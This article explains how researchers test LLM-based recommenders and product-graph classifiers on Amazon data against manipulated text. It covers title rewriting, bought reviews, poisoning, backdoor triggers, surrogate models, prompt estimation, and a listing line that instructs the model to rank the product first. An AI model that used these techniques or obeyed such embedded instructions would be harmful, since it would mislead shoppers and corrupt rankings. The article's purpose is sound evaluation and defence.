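# Testing language-model recommenders and product-graph classifiers against manipulated text on Amazon data

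## How product text reaches a recommendation or a category label

A recommender system picks the few products a given shopper will see from a catalogue of thousands or millions. A product classifier assigns each product to a category, such as Kitchen or Camping. Online shops use both. For most of their history, recommenders relied on purchase records and made little use of text. Since the early 2020s, researchers and companies have built recommenders around language models, which take a product's title, description and reviews as input. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, name ByteDance's HLLM, Kuaishou's OneRec and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus among the systems already in commercial use.

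Sellers write product titles and descriptions, and buyers, or people posing as buyers, write the reviews. Many of these writers earn more when a product ranks higher or sits in a better category, so researchers alter the text and measure how much the recommendations or category labels change. They mostly use Amazon data because large research collections of Amazon reviews and co-purchase records are easy to obtain.

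Suppose a listing for a stainless steel garlic press has a one-line title, a short description and forty reviews, and its seller rewrites part of the text. The effect depends on which system receives the listing and where in that system the rewritten text goes.

### Product numbers and product words

The older kind of recommender does not use product text. It gives each product an ID and a row of numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts the embeddings to predict purchases, which tends to bring products with similar buyers close together. *Where to Go Next for Recommender Systems?* (2023) describes such ID-based models as dominant for over a decade. A seller can rewrite an entire listing without changing the product's embedding. Changing it requires changing the purchase or rating records, which is why the classic attack on recommenders uses fake accounts with invented ratings.

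ID-based models handle new products poorly, because a product that nobody has bought yet has only noise in its row of the embedding table. A text-based model can use the product's title from the first day. *Text Is All You Need* (2023) introduced RecFormer, a recommender that uses text instead of IDs. RecFormer writes out each product's attributes as one "sentence" (the word "colour", then "black", and so on through title and description) and passes a shopper's history to a language model as a series of these sentences.

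In *Understanding ID-Text Complementarity in Sequential Recommendation*, Collins, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a recommender that differed only in how they represented products. One used a trained ID table, and the other used a frozen language model's embedding of each product's title, price, categories and description. On Amazon's Beauty data, the ID version placed the shopper's actual next product in its top ten for 8.21% of users, and the text version did so for 9.37%. Of the users for whom at least one version succeeded, both succeeded for only 47%. Adding the two versions' scores together, with weights tuned on held-out data, raised the success rate to 10.00%.

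So a shop has good reason to keep both signals. If it adds them into one score, rewriting the garlic press's text changes only one of the two terms, so a test on a text-only recommender may overstate the effect of the same rewrite on one that uses both.

### One shopper, one prompt

The most direct way to get a recommendation from a language model is to ask for one. *TALLRec* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this with a fixed prompt that tells the model to answer Yes or No to whether the user will enjoy a new item, then lists the titles the user liked, the titles the user disliked, and the new title. In the paper's example, the user liked *The Godfather* and disliked *Star Wars*, the candidate is *Iron Man*, and the correct answer is No. For the garlic press, the history might hold a chef's knife and a cast iron pan, with the press as the candidate. If the model gives Yes a probability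 of 0.62, the shop can use 0.62 as the press's score and sort all its candidates by score.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, write the general form as

$$\hat{y}_{u,i} = f_\theta(P_{u,i}), \qquad P_{u,i} = [\,t_u,\ t_i,\ x_u,\ x_i\,]$$

Here $t_u$ is the text of the products that user $u$ has bought, $t_i$ is the text of candidate product $i$, and $x_u$ and $x_i$ are the user and product IDs, which some systems leave out. The function $f_\theta$ is the language model with trained weights $\theta$, and $\hat{y}_{u,i}$ is the score.

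The seller writes $t_i$ and also part of $t_u$ for everyone who already owns the garlic press, because their history includes its title. Editing the title therefore changes the prompts the shop uses to score *other* products for those customers. A test that records only the edited product's score misses this effect.

Every tester should first check whether the edited field reaches the model at all. The prompts that Zhang and colleagues list for the four recommenders they studied contain titles and sometimes IDs, but no descriptions. If the seller of the garlic press rewrote a sentence of the description, these four systems would return the same scores as before.

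### Where else the text enters

Prompting a language model to score every pair of user and product is too slow for a large shop. The Beauty data that Zhang and colleagues used has 22,363 users and 12,101 products, so scoring every pair would take about 270 million prompts. Large shops usually use stored embeddings instead. A language model converts each product's text into a vector once, and when a shopper arrives, the system searches for the stored vectors nearest to that shopper's own. Collins and colleagues describe their combined recommender in this way for large catalogues. A seller's edit then has no effect until the shop converts the listing again, so a test that recomputes the vector immediately after each edit assumes that the shop does the same.

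Text also enters through fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general language model to one task. For recommendation this step matters a great deal. When Bao and colleagues put their prompt to general models without fine-tuning, ChatGPT included, the results were about as good as guessing: an AUC near 0.5, where AUC is the chance that a model scores an item the user liked above one the user disliked. After fine-tuning on just 16 examples, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.67 on films and 0.56 on books; with 256 examples it reached 0.72 and 0.64. Those examples are the same kind of prompt with the right answer attached, so they consist largely of product text. If the garlic press appears in them, its seller has written some of the training data. (In a training set of 64 examples, a single example is 1.6% of the whole. A real shop would presumably use far more.)

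The remaining entry point is a retrieval store, a searchable collection of passages such as descriptions, reviews or notes on past conversations. For each request, the system copies the best-matching passages into the prompt. Wang and colleagues describe a growing family of recommenders that work as agents, which keep a memory of each user, call retrieval tools and revise their choices over several steps. In these systems, one review of the garlic press can end up in the prompt for a shopper who asked only for "a gift for someone who cooks".

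### The listing as a node in a graph

The classifier instead predicts a product's category, often using purchase records as well as text. For example, customers who bought the garlic press also bought a cutting board, a chopping bowl and a pocket corkscrew. Treating each product as a node and linking products bought together gives a text-attributed graph, in which every node has a text. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, write this graph as $G = (V, E, S)$, where $V$ is the set of nodes, $E$ the links and $S$ the texts. Node classification means predicting the categories of unlabelled nodes from a few labelled ones. Their sample of ogbn-products, an Amazon co-purchase network, has 12,011 products in 47 categories, with a tenth of the products labelled for training.

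The source of a product node's text varies between datasets. *LLM as GNN* (2025) describes two Amazon graphs with 12 categories each. In the History graph, a book's text is its title and description. In the Photo graph, an electronic product's text is a user review, the most upvoted one where votes exist and a random one otherwise. Sellers in the Photo graph therefore don't directly control the text, and an attacker would need a review that gathers votes.

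A graph neural network (GNN) combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. The simplest step is a plain average, which *Meta-learning optimizes predictions of missing links in real-world networks* (2025) spells out:

$$h_v' = \frac{1}{|N(v)|+1}\sum_{u \,\in\, N(v)\cup\{v\}} h_u$$

The vector $h_v$ represents the text of node $v$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $h_v'$ is the new vector. A real layer then multiplies the average by a matrix of trained weights and applies a nonlinear function. For now, we omit both steps and give each vector two entries, one for how kitchen-like the text is and one for how camping-like it is.

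A product-graph classifier might label a garlic press by averaging its text vector with those of three linked products, where the first number in each vector represents Kitchen and the second represents camping gear. If the press has the vector (0.9, 0.1) and its neighbors are a cutting board (0.8, 0.2), a chopping bowl (0.7, 0.3) and a corkscrew (0.6, 0.4), the average is (0.75, 0.25) and the press is labeled Kitchen. If the seller then rewrites the text to get the press listed among camping gear, changing its vector to (0.1, 0.9), the average becomes (0.55, 0.45) and the label is still Kitchen.

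Suppose the corkscrew's only neighbour is the garlic press. The edit changes the corkscrew's average from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.35, 0.65), which moves it to Camping even though nobody changed its listing.

| Case | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Garlic press, own text only | (0.90, 0.10) Kitchen | (0.10, 0.90) Camping |
| Garlic press, averaged with three neighbours | (0.75, 0.25) Kitchen | (0.55, 0.45) Kitchen |
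| Corkscrew, averaged with the press alone | (0.75, 0.25) Kitchen | (0.35, 0.65) Camping |

When a GNN takes a plain average over a product and its $n$ neighbours, the product's own text has a weight of $1/(n+1)$, so the effect of changing that text depends on how dense the graph is. In the ogbn-products sample that Ma and colleagues used, a product has fewer than four neighbours on average; in the Photo graph it has at least 18. The same rewrite would therefore count for roughly a fifth of the average in one graph and a nineteenth or less in the other, even with identical models. Most GNNs also stack two such layers, so a change to one product's text can reach the neighbours of its neighbours.

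GNNs differ in how much they dilute a product's own text. The graph convolutional network of *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016) computes something close to the average, but discounts a neighbour that has many links of its own. The garlic press then has a weight of about 0.35 in the corkscrew's sum, down from 0.5, and the corkscrew is still labelled Camping. GraphSAGE, from *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017), combines the neighbours first and then places the result beside the node's own vector. After the edit, the garlic press enters the next step as (0.1, 0.9) next to its neighbours' average of (0.7, 0.3). Its own text is therefore undiluted when the trained weights are applied, and those weights determine how much it counts.

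### Text as a vector, text as words

A language model can play two roles in this process. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2023) named them "LLMs-as-Enhancers" and "LLMs-as-Predictors" in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Learning on Graphs*, and robustness researchers have adopted the terms.

In an LLM-enhanced GNN, the language model acts as an enhancer that prepares the features, and a GNN makes the prediction. Older pipelines turned the text into word counts, but here a language model turns it into a vector, and everything in the averaging example then applies. Most versions encode the listing directly. In some, a large model such as GPT-3.5 first writes an explanation or a list of key terms for the product, and a smaller model encodes the original text together with that addition.

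A language model used as a predictor, called a graph language model, produces the category itself. *TrustGLM* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) defines the model's input as a sequence of vectors for some neighbouring nodes, followed by the tokens (word pieces) of the node's own text. The model continues the sequence by writing the name of a category. The garlic press's description therefore appears word for word in the input.

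Several well-known systems depart from this textbook case. In *LLaGA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a separate encoder turns each text into a vector, and a small trained network maps the vectors into the language model's input space, so the listing never reaches the model as words. One version supplies the node's own vector, then the average of its neighbours' vectors, then the average one step further out. For the garlic press, the first vector changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), while the second stays at (0.7, 0.3) because that average excludes the node itself. GOFA, which *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (2026) describes, uses one language model to compress text and links into a fixed number of vectors and a second one to answer from them. A prompt can instead describe the whole neighbourhood in ordinary language. If it includes the neighbours' descriptions,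 the seller's sentence also appears, as words, in the prompt that classifies the corkscrew.

These routes matter because a sentence can affect a system in more than one way. It can change what the text seems to be about, and that effect survives when the text is converted into a vector. It can also be an instruction to the software. If an encoder turns the instruction into a vector, the GNN only does arithmetic on it and cannot follow it. A graph language model that takes in the raw tokens might follow it. So might GPT-3.5 in the enhancers that ask it for an explanation, because it processes the raw listing before any averaging. "Text attack on a graph model" is therefore too coarse a description of a test. The description should also include the form in which the altered text reached the model and how many neighbours it was averaged with.

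### Before training or after it

Attacks also differ in when the change is made. A poisoning attack changes the data a model learns from, and the damage ends up in the trained weights. An inference-time attack, also known as evasion, changes the input to a model that has already been trained. If a seller rewrites the garlic press listing before the shop collects its training data, that is poisoning, whereas the same rewrite a month after training ended is an inference-time attack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared rewriting titles at test time with adding fake users to the training data.

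Training and test data are harder to separate in graphs. A GNN often trains on the whole graph, including the texts of products that have no label yet. An altered listing can therefore influence training through its neighbours even if it is not a labelled training example.

Ma and colleagues combine evasion and poisoning. They leave the language model's weights unchanged, because poisoning a model of that size takes substantial resources. They use evasion methods to perturb product texts, then train the GNN on the vectors the language model produces from them. The altered text is an inference-time attack on the language model and a poisoning attack on the GNN, so a description of the attack has to name the component being attacked.

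If a seller plants an altered description in a retrieval store, the system may copy the passage into prompts for months. No weight has changed, so by the definition above this is an inference-time attack. It still resembles poisoning, because the attacker acts once, in advance, and affects many later shoppers. The label matters less than what it would take to undo the damage. With a plain prompt, restoring the old listing is enough. With stored embeddings, the shop must also recompute the listing's embedding, and with a retrieval store it must find and delete the planted passage. An agent's memory is harder to clean, because the agent may already have written its own notes based on the altered text, and those notes remain after the text is removed. A poisoned model needs retraining on clean data. Researchers who publish such a test should therefore state where the altered text was stored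 and which of these parts they rebuilt before measuring.

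## Deciding who could change the text, when and with what knowledge

A recommender that withstands a seller with one listing may fail against a company that supplies its training data. A claim of robustness therefore means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can spend, and what they can change and when. The tester should write the threat model before running any tests, because after an attack works they may be tempted to invent an attacker who could have carried it out.

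### The parts of a threat model

Most attackers with money at stake want to promote a product. Our seller wants the garlic press to appear in more shoppers' recommendation lists. Some attackers want a rival's press to drop out of those lists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, call both attacks targeted and distinguish them from non-targeted attacks, which make recommendations worse in general. Against a product classifier, a targeted attack aims for a wrong label, such as Camping for the press.

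The attacker's goal determines what a test should measure. *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu et al., 2027) measures the share of users whose top-K list contains the promoted product, excluding users who already have a recorded interaction with it. This measure suits a seller, who wants new buyers. A tester who reported only overall accuracy could miss the attack entirely, because one product can enter thousands of lists while accuracy barely changes. A seller gains nothing from making recommendations worse in general, so a test of that needs a different attacker, perhaps a competing shop or a vandal.

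The attacker in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (Oh, Verma and Kumar, 2024) is a seller who can edit the descriptions of their own products but not the prices or images. The seller cannot change other sellers' listings or add users or purchases, and the attack happens after the recommender has been trained and its weights frozen. In a real shop, sellers can edit at any time but usually don't know when the shop will next train its model, so they can't choose between poisoning and an inference-time attack.

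The attack budget limits how much the attacker may change or add. Researchers mostly state it as a number of words or a percentage of users. It is easier to judge when converted into what an attacker would have to obtain. For the Beauty data, which has 22,363 users, a budget of one percent is about 224 accounts, each with a purchase history that looks real. Whether that is modest depends on where the accounts come from.

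In one possible threat model for the garlic press, the seller wants it to appear in the top ten recommendations for shoppers who have never bought it, and can rewrite only that listing's title and description. The rewrite happens after training, and the shop then recomputes the listing's embedding. The seller can see public listings and the recommendations shown to five accounts, but not the prompt or the scores. The seller may try three rewrites of at most fifteen words each. The label "black-box text attack" alone would leave most of these details unspecified.

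### Who can change what

Five kinds of actor cover most of what researchers simulate.

| Actor | What they can change | When | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Titles and descriptions of their own products | Any time, subject to the shop's checks | Public listings and reviews; where their products appear |
| Paid reviewer | A review and a rating, plus a genuine purchase record | After buying; the review stays until the shop deletes it | Public pages |
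| Operator of fake accounts | Many reviews, ratings and purchases, and through them some links between products | Before the shop's next training run, or before it next copies reviews into a prompt | Public pages; recommendations shown to those accounts |
| Supplier of a dataset | Any text, label or link in the dataset | Before training | The whole dataset, but usually not the finished model |
| Platform testing itself | Everything, including the prompt and the weights | Any time | Everything |

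Yang and colleagues note that merchants normally maintain titles and descriptions themselves, through interfaces the platform provides. But when Amazon announced its *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* in April 2026, it said that automated systems scan billions of attempted changes to product pages every day for signs of abuse. A test that sends every rewritten title straight to the model assumes that this screening would have stopped none of them.

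A seller has much less control over a product graph. The link between the cutting board and the chopping bowl exists because other people bought both, and the seller of the garlic press cannot remove it. An attack that deletes the links whose loss most harms the classifier therefore requires a dataset supplier or an insider, even if a paper describes the attacker as a dishonest seller. Adding a link is easier, because the seller can have some accounts buy the press together with a popular camping stove. In the Photo graph, the text of a node comes from a customer review, so the relevant attacker is someone who buys reviews and votes.

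#### Paid reviewers

There is unusually direct evidence that paid reviewers exist. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers, and over nine months they recorded about 1,500 products whose sellers were soliciting fake reviews. Between late March and October 2020, the economists found about 23 such groups active on a typical day. Each group averaged about 16,000 members and 568 requests a day, though the same seller or reviewer may appear in several groups.

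To buy a review, the seller describes the product to a reviewer and gives search keywords instead of a link, so that Amazon has less to detect. The reviewer finds the product, buys it at full price, typically waits ten days, posts five stars with a long text and photos, and gets the money back through PayPal. About 15% of products also came with a commission, $6.24 on average. Because the purchase is real, Amazon marks the review as a verified purchase. Sellers accept only reviewers in the United States who have reviewed before.

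The paid reviewer is a real person with a purchase history that the seller didn't choose, whereas many fake-account attacks invent the whole history, picking each earlier purchase so that the model will link it to the target. Zhao and colleagues give their attacker a small number of fake accounts and forged interactions, which fits someone who runs such accounts much better than a seller in a Facebook group. To model the Facebook group, a tester could take real users from the dataset, leave their histories unchanged, and append the garlic press and a five-star review. That attack is probably weaker, but there is good evidence that people carry it out.

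He and colleagues also found that the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled in the weeks after a seller bought fake reviews. Average ratings rose and then fell back within two to four weeks, while sales rank and search position were still better after more than four weeks. To separate the effect of the reviews from that of advertising or price cuts, the economists used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before this period got no boost in ratings but otherwise behaved similarly, so they served as a control group. The comparison showed that manipulated ratings significantly improved sales rank. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many buyers felt misled.

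Amazon eventually deleted about half of the reviews on these products, with an average delay of more than 100 days. For a poisoning test this delay may be the most useful number in the study. A shop that retrains every week would train on such a review about fourteen times before removing it. (The figures describe 2020, and the sample contains only products found in these groups, so they don't give the share of all Amazon products with bought reviews.)

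Amazon (2024) reported blocking more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023. For 2024 the company put the number above 275 million, and listed sign-in activity, review history and connections between accounts among the signals it uses. For 2025 it said only "hundreds of millions", so outsiders can't tell whether the number rose or fell. It also said that its legal actions that year led to the closure of more than 100 websites that tried to facilitate fake reviews and scams. These counts show that people keep trying to post fake reviews, but they don't measure how many get through to be read by a recommender.

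A review can also reach a model as part of a summary. Amazon's *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* describes generative AI that condenses reviews into highlights on the product page. If a recommender takes in a few sentences summarizing forty reviews, and ten of those reviews were bought, the bought ones may shape a good part of the summary.

Language models also change the cost of some attacks more than others. When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted its rule on fake reviews in 2024, it attributed their prevalence partly to generative AI tools that make them easier to write, according to Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule Announced*. Amazon's 2025 figure includes no separate count of AI-written reviews, so it doesn't show how common they have become. In the study of the Facebook groups, most of the cost of a fake review was the product itself, which writing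 tools don't reduce. He and colleagues also note that Amazon more easily filters reviews from bots and from low-paid workers with limited English. Fluent machine-written text would remove poor English as a clue, so the tools presumably help operators of fake accounts more than sellers who already pay real customers.

#### Dataset suppliers and the platform

A dataset supplier could be a firm that sells product data, or someone who alters a public collection before others download it. Unlike a seller, a supplier can change the text of every listing, the category labels, and the links between other firms' products. Some backdoor attacks need this access. Wang and colleagues explain that in a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger in product descriptions during training, and the trained model then recommends any target product whose text contains the trigger, whatever the shopper likes.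 The trigger must therefore be in the training data and later in the listing that the finished model reads. A seller whose listings are included in the shop's training data might be able to put it in both, but with only as many training examples as those listings provide.

The table includes the platform because it often runs the test itself. Oh and colleagues treat this as a separate scenario, in which a company such as Amazon attacks its own recommender to estimate how badly a rewritten description could distort it. The company uses full access, which no outsider has, because it is estimating the worst case.

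### What the attacker can see

Researchers classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker sees everything, including the model's weights and the prompt. A gray-box attacker sees the data but not the model, and a black-box attacker sees only outputs. Papers don't always apply these labels consistently. Oh and colleagues' black-box seller knows neither the weights nor the training data but can obtain a ranked list or one product's rank. Yang and colleagues' black-box attacker may use public purchase interactions and product data and may probe the system repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues' black-box attacker sees part of the interaction data and can send a limited number of queries. By the strict definitions, the last two are closer to gray-box, so it is safer to list what the attacker sees than to rely on the label.

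#### The hidden prompt

A seller writes part of the text in the shop's prompt but does not see the rest, which also affects how a language model responds. Wang and colleagues describe two such effects. The first, context bias, is a tendency to rely too heavily on auxiliary words such as the task description, which favours products associated with those words. The second is a preference for candidates near the start of the list. Suppose the shop's prompt asks for "practical gifts". A seller who knew this could add the word "gift" to the title of the garlic press, while one who didn't would have to guess and might use the fifteen permitted words on something useless.

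Zhao and colleagues call earlier attacks that need direct access to the prompt "fundamentally ill-posed", because shops keep prompts secret. This seems right as a criticism of claims about sellers, but it goes too far as a criticism of the experiments, because a platform has its own prompt and may reasonably want to know how much damage a leak would do. Their own attack, PUDA, estimates the prompt from observed behaviour, so secrecy makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. An evaluator can check how much the prompt matters by optimising a product title against one prompt and measuring the effect under several others with the same meaning. If the gain disappears under a paraphrased prompt, an outsider would have trouble achieving it.

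#### Queries

Attack algorithms improve a text by trying versions and observing the response, so the form of the response matters as much as the number of tries. A recommender that scores products by the probability of "Yes" might give the press 0.31 before an edit and 0.34 after it. An attacker who sees these scores knows that the edit helped. A seller who sees only the list of ten products learns nothing, because the press is missing from the list both before and after the edit. An attacker who sees ranks learns much more than the seller, because a move from place 4,000 to place 2,000 is visible.

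Querying a recommender is also harder in a real shop than in a laboratory. Zhao and colleagues sensibly limit the number of queries and withhold token probabilities, but their attacker submits slightly altered purchase histories to the model and records what it recommends. Each history takes one line of code in the laboratory, but in a shop an account must actually have that history, so a thousand queries could require a thousand accounts, or one account whose record changes a thousand times. A test report should therefore give the number of queries and what each would require outside the laboratory.

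#### Partial data

An outsider also does not see all purchases. Zhao and colleagues point out that many Amazon customers never publish a review, so public reviews reveal only some of the interactions on which a shop trains. Their experiment therefore trains the victim model on the full dataset and gives the attacker a subset. If researchers instead give the attacker the whole training file, the attacker knows every purchase in the dataset. That would be accurate for a dataset supplier but is far too much for a seller, so an honest test of a seller's attack would vary the share of interactions the attacker sees and show how the result changes.

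#### Surrogate models

An attacker who can't inspect the real model, or can't query it often enough, can build a stand-in called a surrogate model. The attacker collects examples of the real model's behaviour, trains a local model to reproduce them, designs the altered text on the local copy, where queries cost nothing, and finally uses that text on the real system. Oh and colleagues fit their surrogate by making its scores match the real ones:

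$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{surrogate}} = \sum_{(u,i)} \big(\Theta(u,i;\mathcal{M}) - \Theta(u,i;\mathcal{M}')\big)^2$$

Here $\Theta(u,i;\mathcal{M})$ is the score the real recommender $\mathcal{M}$ gives product $i$ for user $u$, and $\mathcal{M}'$ is the surrogate. If the real recommender gives the garlic press a score of 0.62 for one shopper and the surrogate gives it 0.52, that pair adds 0.01 to the sum. Training changes the surrogate to shrink the total.

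The formula needs scores, but the seller in Oh and colleagues' black-box scenario can obtain only ranks. Turning ranks into training signals takes an extra step, and an evaluator should find out what it was, because that step determines how much the attacker knew. The evaluator should also check how closely the surrogate resembles its target. A surrogate with the same architecture, text encoder and training data as the real model will be a closer copy than an outsider could expect to build. Oh and colleagues' seller doesn't know which text encoder the shop uses, so a fair test of that seller would use different encoders for the surrogate and the target.

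Testers should report an attack's effect on the real model rather than its success on the surrogate, because a rewritten title can put a product third in the surrogate's list and fortieth in the real model's. They should also report how well the two models agree on ordinary products, for example as the share of top-ten recommendations they have in common. This figure helps explain failed attacks, since a failure doesn't show that the real model is robust if the surrogate was a poor copy.

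### When an edit counts as an attack

Sellers are supposed to improve their listings, so a definition that counts every rank-raising edit as an attack would also count ordinary good copywriting. Oh and colleagues' definition comes close to this. Their attacker succeeds if the rewritten description scores higher than the original for every user. The attacker also tries to keep the two texts similar in meaning, but neither condition requires the new text to be true.

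A steel press titled "Garlic press" could be retitled in three ways. One new title adds "stainless steel, dishwasher safe", which is correct. Another adds "chosen by professional kitchens" because one café once bought the press. The third adds "titanium", which is false. Each might raise the press from fourteenth place to eighth. In the first case the recommender has probably worked as intended, since shoppers looking for a dishwasher-safe press can now find one. The second title has some basis but misleads shoppers. With the third, the shop is recommending a titanium press that doesn't exist.

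A similarity score can't separate accurate edits from false ones. Steel and titanium are both kitchen metals, so swapping one word for the other may barely change a sentence's embedding, whereas adding two accurate facts to a two-word title may change it a lot. A filter that rejects large embedding changes could therefore reject the accurate edit and accept the false one. Fluency doesn't separate them either, because a false sentence can be fluent. To check truth, testers need to compare the claims in the new text with recorded product facts such as material, size and price, or have people do so.

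Some sentences are harder to classify as manipulation. Wang and colleagues' textual attacks include adding a line that calls the product the most popular choice among customers. That line is true of the best-selling press in the shop. It is also ordinary advertising, and Yang and colleagues found that generic marketing language in harmless listings can set off false alarms in a detector. Whether the line is manipulation seems to depend on whether the claim is accurate and whether the model gives it more weight than it deserves. Giving it too much weight would be a flaw in the recommender even if every seller were honest.

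An instruction to the model, such as one telling it to rank this product first, is a clearer case. It gives the shopper no information and has no honest version, so an evaluator can count it as an attack without checking any facts about the press.

For the rest, the tester can add a control condition in which a person or a language model improves the same listing without access to the recommender, aiming only for a clear and accurate description. Suppose the press appears in the top ten for 2% of shoppers with its old title, 5% after the honest rewrite, and 6% after the attack. Comparing the attack only with the old title would attribute four percentage points to it, although good writing accounts for three of them. The attacker gained the remaining point by optimising against the recommender. The two comparisons differ most when the old title is unusually poor, as it is in this example.

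### What the law prohibits

Legal limits on changing the text mainly concern reviews. In the US, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect in October 2024, and its full text is attached to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025). A business may not write, create or sell a review that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, used the product, or had the experience described. It may not buy such a review if it knew or should have known that the review was false, and it may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. A star rating without text counts as a review, so the rule can also cover fake accounts that leave only ratings. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

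The rule covers only some of the actors in the table. According to FTC staff, brokers of fake reviews can be liable, but ordinary consumers who take money for them are not. A shop that only hosts reviews isn't liable for fake ones either, and the rule doesn't require it to screen them. The staff also distinguish between experience and opinion. A business that sells a made-up account of using the garlic press breaks the rule, but the rule doesn't cover a real user who falsely claims to like it. Both reviews might change a recommender's output in the same direction, so a tester can't use legality to decide which reviews to include.

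The rule doesn't cover titles and descriptions because they aren't reviews, but the FTC Act's broader ban on deceptive practices can apply to false claims in them. The claim "titanium" would risk violating that ban, "dishwasher safe" would not, and "chosen by professional kitchens" would be open to legal dispute.

The FTC stepped up enforcement of the review rule in December 2025, when it warned ten companies about possible violations. In April 2026 it brought a case against the supplement seller TruHeight, alleging that the company's employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on its website. The final order sets a $4 million judgment but partly suspends it because the company and its two principals say they cannot pay the full amount. They must pay $750,000.

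A complaint that Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* dates to 11 May 2026 comes closest to ranking. The US government and the state of Illinois accuse Premium Home Service, a Chicago company, of creating thousands of profiles for home-repair firms that didn't exist. The FTC alleges that common search keywords in the profiles diverted tens of thousands of consumers to them, and that fake five-star reviews diluted the genuine one-star ones. An operator who can create the products as well as the reviews has more power than any seller in the table, and more than most published attacks on recommenders assume.

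Two FTC cases from October 2026 show that the charges over fake reviews can depend on evidence of who wrote them. According to The Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026), the FTC charged Digital Forensics under the rule because the company allegedly had employees post reviews and paid outsiders, some of them rideshare drivers, to write others. GovAssist faces only the general deception charge over its reviews because the complaint doesn't identify who wrote or bought them.

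The law is less settled for companies that sell writing tools. In 2024 the FTC reached an order with Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate consumer reviews. The order, approved by three votes to two, barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating such reviews. By the end of 2025 the FTC had set the order aside on its own initiative, which DLA Piper (2025) calls an exceptionally rare step. The rule still covers AI-written fake reviews, so a business that uses such a tool to write reviews from invented customers remains liable.

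Sites that publish reviews have more duties under European law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended with effect from May 2022, bans submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews. It also bans a trader from stating that reviews come from people who used the product unless the trader takes reasonable steps to check. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews and concealed paid ones since April 2025, and sites that publish reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of worldwide turnover. In June 2025 it obtained undertakings from Amazon that also cover "catalogue abuse", in which a seller attaches the good reviews of one product to a different one. The seller of the garlic press, for example, could attach several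 hundred genuine, verified reviews of a popular saucepan to the press. A filter for fake text would have no reason to flag them, and a recommender that reads reviews would treat them as evidence about the press.

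## Choosing Amazon data, target products and measures

Zhang et al. and Zhao et al. both attacked recommenders on Amazon datasets called Beauty, but one dataset has 22,363 users and 12,101 products, and the other has 40,226 users and 54,542 products. Amazon review data come in several releases, and researchers cut and filter them differently while keeping the old names. To understand what a test measured, readers therefore need to know which data the testers used, which products they attacked and what they counted, as well as the threat model.

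### Review collections

*Bridging Language and Items for Retrieval and Recommendation* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares four releases of Amazon reviews. Hou, Li and colleagues collected the latest release in Julian McAuley's research group at UC San Diego.

| Release | Reviews | Users | Products | Latest review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 34.7 million | 6.6 million | 2.4 million | March 2013 |
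| 2014 | 82.5 million | 21.1 million | 9.9 million | July 2014 |
| 2018 | 233.1 million | 43.5 million | 15.2 million | October 2018 |
| 2023 | 571.5 million | 54.5 million | 48.2 million | September 2023 |

Each record is one review, with its text, star rating and time. *REGEN* (2025) lists title, description, category and price as the product fields that accompany each review in the 2018 release.

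Old releases remain in use. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) tests recommenders on the Beauty, Sports and Toys categories, with reviews that end in July 2014. Sellers wrote those titles years before shops ranked products with language models. (If today's sellers already write with such models in mind, a further rewrite may gain them less than it gains a seller from 2014.)

Most recommender tests also filter the data, usually with a "5-core" filter, which keeps only users and products with at least five reviews each. Removing some users or products can leave others with fewer than five, so researchers repeat the filter until every remaining user and product has at least five. Suppose the garlic press has six reviews, two of them from people who reviewed nothing else. Removing those two people leaves the press with four reviews, so it is removed too, and a shopper who had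 five reviews, including one of the press, now has four.

Zhang and colleagues use 5-core data for Beauty, Toys (19,412 users, 11,924 products) and Sports (35,598 users, 18,357 products). Zhao and colleagues apply the same threshold to the 2018 release. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* drops users with fewer than five reviews but mentions no threshold for products. Hou and colleagues don't filter their Amazon data because they want to preserve its natural distribution. Their users have between 2.45 and 3.53 products on average, depending on the category, compared with 7.7 in Zhang and colleagues' Beauty data.

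The 5-core filter removes new products, whose sellers have a strong reason to manipulate text. A recommender that combines purchase records with text must rely mostly on the text for a new product, so a rewrite would probably change the ranking of a week-old garlic press more than that of one with five years of sales. A test on 5-core data can't measure this difference.

The 2023 release has a different gap. Hou and colleagues sampled user identifiers from public Amazon pages and collected every review by those users, so shoppers' histories are complete but a product's list of reviews may not be. If the press has forty reviews on Amazon and the sample includes thirty of the reviewers, the data contain only thirty reviews. Ten bought reviews added by a tester would then make up a quarter of the total, but only a fifth on Amazon.

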